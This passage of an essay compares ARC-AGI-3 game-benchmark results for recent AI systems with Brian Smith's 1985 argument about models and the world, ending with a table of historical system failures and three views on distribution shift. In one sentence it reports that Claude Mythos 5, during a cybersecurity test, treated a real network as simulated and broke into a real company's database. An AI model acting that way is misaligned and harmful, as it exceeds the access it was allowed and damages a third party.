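It is hard to know what is new to a system trained on much of the internet. One way round this is to test the system on something invented for the purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation's own studio designed for testing AI systems. A system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, and each level builds on the ones before.

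The designers required every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs joined together. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private ones mostly work differently from the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them had to finish it without help.

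The score measures efficiency. A system scores (h/a)² on each level it finishes, where h is the number of actions people need and a is the number the system takes, so taking twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. The testers stop a system after about five times as many actions as people need, so any level it finishes scores roughly 4 percent or more. In March 2026 the best of four leading systems scored 0.50 percent overall. Later levels count for more, so a score that low means it finished few levels after the easy opening ones.

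The next systems did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, to 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The 100 percent score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's systems. On the standard setup the score was 70.3 percent, an ARC Prize figure reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a system chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps the system's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. OpenAI argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its systems work this way in ordinary products. The adapted setup contains no hints about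 the games, so the higher score is a fair measure of what the system can do with a working memory.

Testing with specially written help would have been less informative. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one handmade set of aids raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. Developers may also have trained newer systems on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code, in which 3 means green, although its instructions didn't mention it. Such training could account for some of the rise, but a system still has to discover the rules of the private games while playing.

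ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the previous version did this in September. That version wrote compact notes about where objects were, how they moved and which actions to take next. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. In a separate test where it could write programs, it built tools for each game. One of these tools, for a maze with guards, compared its predictions with what happened.

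In 1985 nobody had a theory of the link between a model and the world, and programs could do little about that link themselves. GPT-6 Astra built a model of each game, checked it against the game and corrected it. This is the kind of feedback Smith described for an industrial robot, and it helps only where small mistakes are tolerable, as they are in the games but not in a missile launch.

### Coping with a case and having reason to rely on it

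A system can do the right thing in a new case even if people had no good reason beforehand to rely on it. The captain at Thule coped well with the moon, but nobody who planned the warning system could have known that he would.

The game scores are excellent evidence that a system can cope, but weaker evidence that it can be relied on. Even if the 55 games in the private set used for these scores were a random sample of some larger collection, a system that finished them all could still fail on up to 5 percent of that collection, at 95 percent confidence. That collection would include only games that this studio might have made. ARC Prize warns that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. They are close to what Smith, borrowing from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, called "systematic domains", where the objects and their relationships are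 clear and regular.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system's ability to build models of the games impressive, but writes that the key question is how robust it is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what a user wanted. That is one commentator's judgement and not a measurement, but it illustrates a gap that someone who knew only the game scores would probably not have predicted.

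Skill in new situations can also make a mistake worse. In cases its rules didn't cover, the billing program could do nothing worse than print a silly bill. During its cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 handled an unfamiliar network skilfully but wrongly treated it as simulated, and so broke into a real company's database.

Smith anticipated part of this. He did not rule out computers with responsibility and judgement, though he thought the AI of his day was as far from them as "mosquitos are from flying to the moon". He argued that even a responsible computer would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do, because it would still reason from partial models. His remark that programs have no common sense is out of date, but his view that trust has to come from experience in real use fits these systems well, since a long record of coping with varied situations is the best reason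 to rely on them.

### What was missing in each case

Sorting the cases by what was missing gives a different grouping from sorting them by whether people wrote the system or trained it:

| Case | What was missing | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Thule radar | The moon, as a source of echoes | Asking the Millstone Hill engineers, or recording echoes for a month |
| Flutter radars | An accurate description of birds | A trial on the site during migration |
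| Factoring program | A condition ruling out 1 and C | Running the program once |
| MYCIN and cholera | The patient's possible death | A doctor reading the advice |
| Chapar | Messages that arrive twice | A test on an unreliable network |
| Pneumonia system | Enough images in which hospital and diagnosis did not go together | Counting diagnoses at each hospital |
| Income system in Puerto Rico | The local economy | Some correct answers from Puerto Rico |
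| CoinRun agent | Levels with the coin somewhere else | Moving the coin |
| Waymo and the towed pickup | Vehicles that move in a different direction from the way they face | A trial with a vehicle towed at an angle |
| X-ray system from 2018 | COVID-19 | Nothing available in 2018 |

The last column is easy to fill in afterwards, and most of the remedies require someone to suspect the problem already. But recording echoes for a month, running the factoring program and collecting answers from Puerto Rico would each have exposed the omission to people who didn't know what to look for.

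A test on a bad network exposed the false assumption in Chapar's proof. The pneumonia system learned from data, but someone could have found the danger by reading the labels. So the best way to find an omission does not depend on whether the system was programmed or trained.

### Three verdicts

These cases could all be read as examples of one problem. In every row of the table except the factoring program, people relied on a false assumption about the world that their check did not test. Smith took this view of simulation, which he called "really just our whole subject welling up all over again", though he did not discuss learned systems. The moon, COVID-19 and towed pickup cases support this reading most strongly, because in each the system encountered something in use that was outside the stand-in. In these cases it hardly matters whether the stand-in was a document, a set of images or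 a simulator.

The opposite view is that these are two separate problems that can both be roughly summed up as "it only works relative to its assumptions". The sorting program supports this view because its proof still holds when the mix of inputs changes, whereas the same change is enough to harm a learned system. The factoring program supports it too, because its mistake had nothing to do with a change in the world. So do the regular lines that Miller and colleagues found, since a proof gives no comparable way to predict performance outside its model.

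An intermediate view is that the two problems are related but distinct. The same four-premise argument applies to both, but they differ in what is missing and therefore in the remedy. Reweighting old data can correct for a change in the mix of inputs, but not for a model that omits the moon. New answers from Puerto Rico correct a system that predicts income, while the factoring program needs a better specification. The birds on the DEW Line also support this view, because engineers had included birds in their model and could improve the description by measurement, as developers do with a learned system.

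Whether distribution shift is the same problem as the one described in 1985 depends partly on whether we group problems by cause or by remedy. Nearly every case involves a false assumption about the world, so grouping by cause favours a single problem. Grouping by remedy favours a family of problems, and seems more useful for anyone who has to decide what to check. The resulting boundary is unexpected, because a moon missing from a written list and a moon missing from training recordings are more alike than either is to a winter in which more patients have flu, although the recordings and the flu season are both examples of distribution shift.
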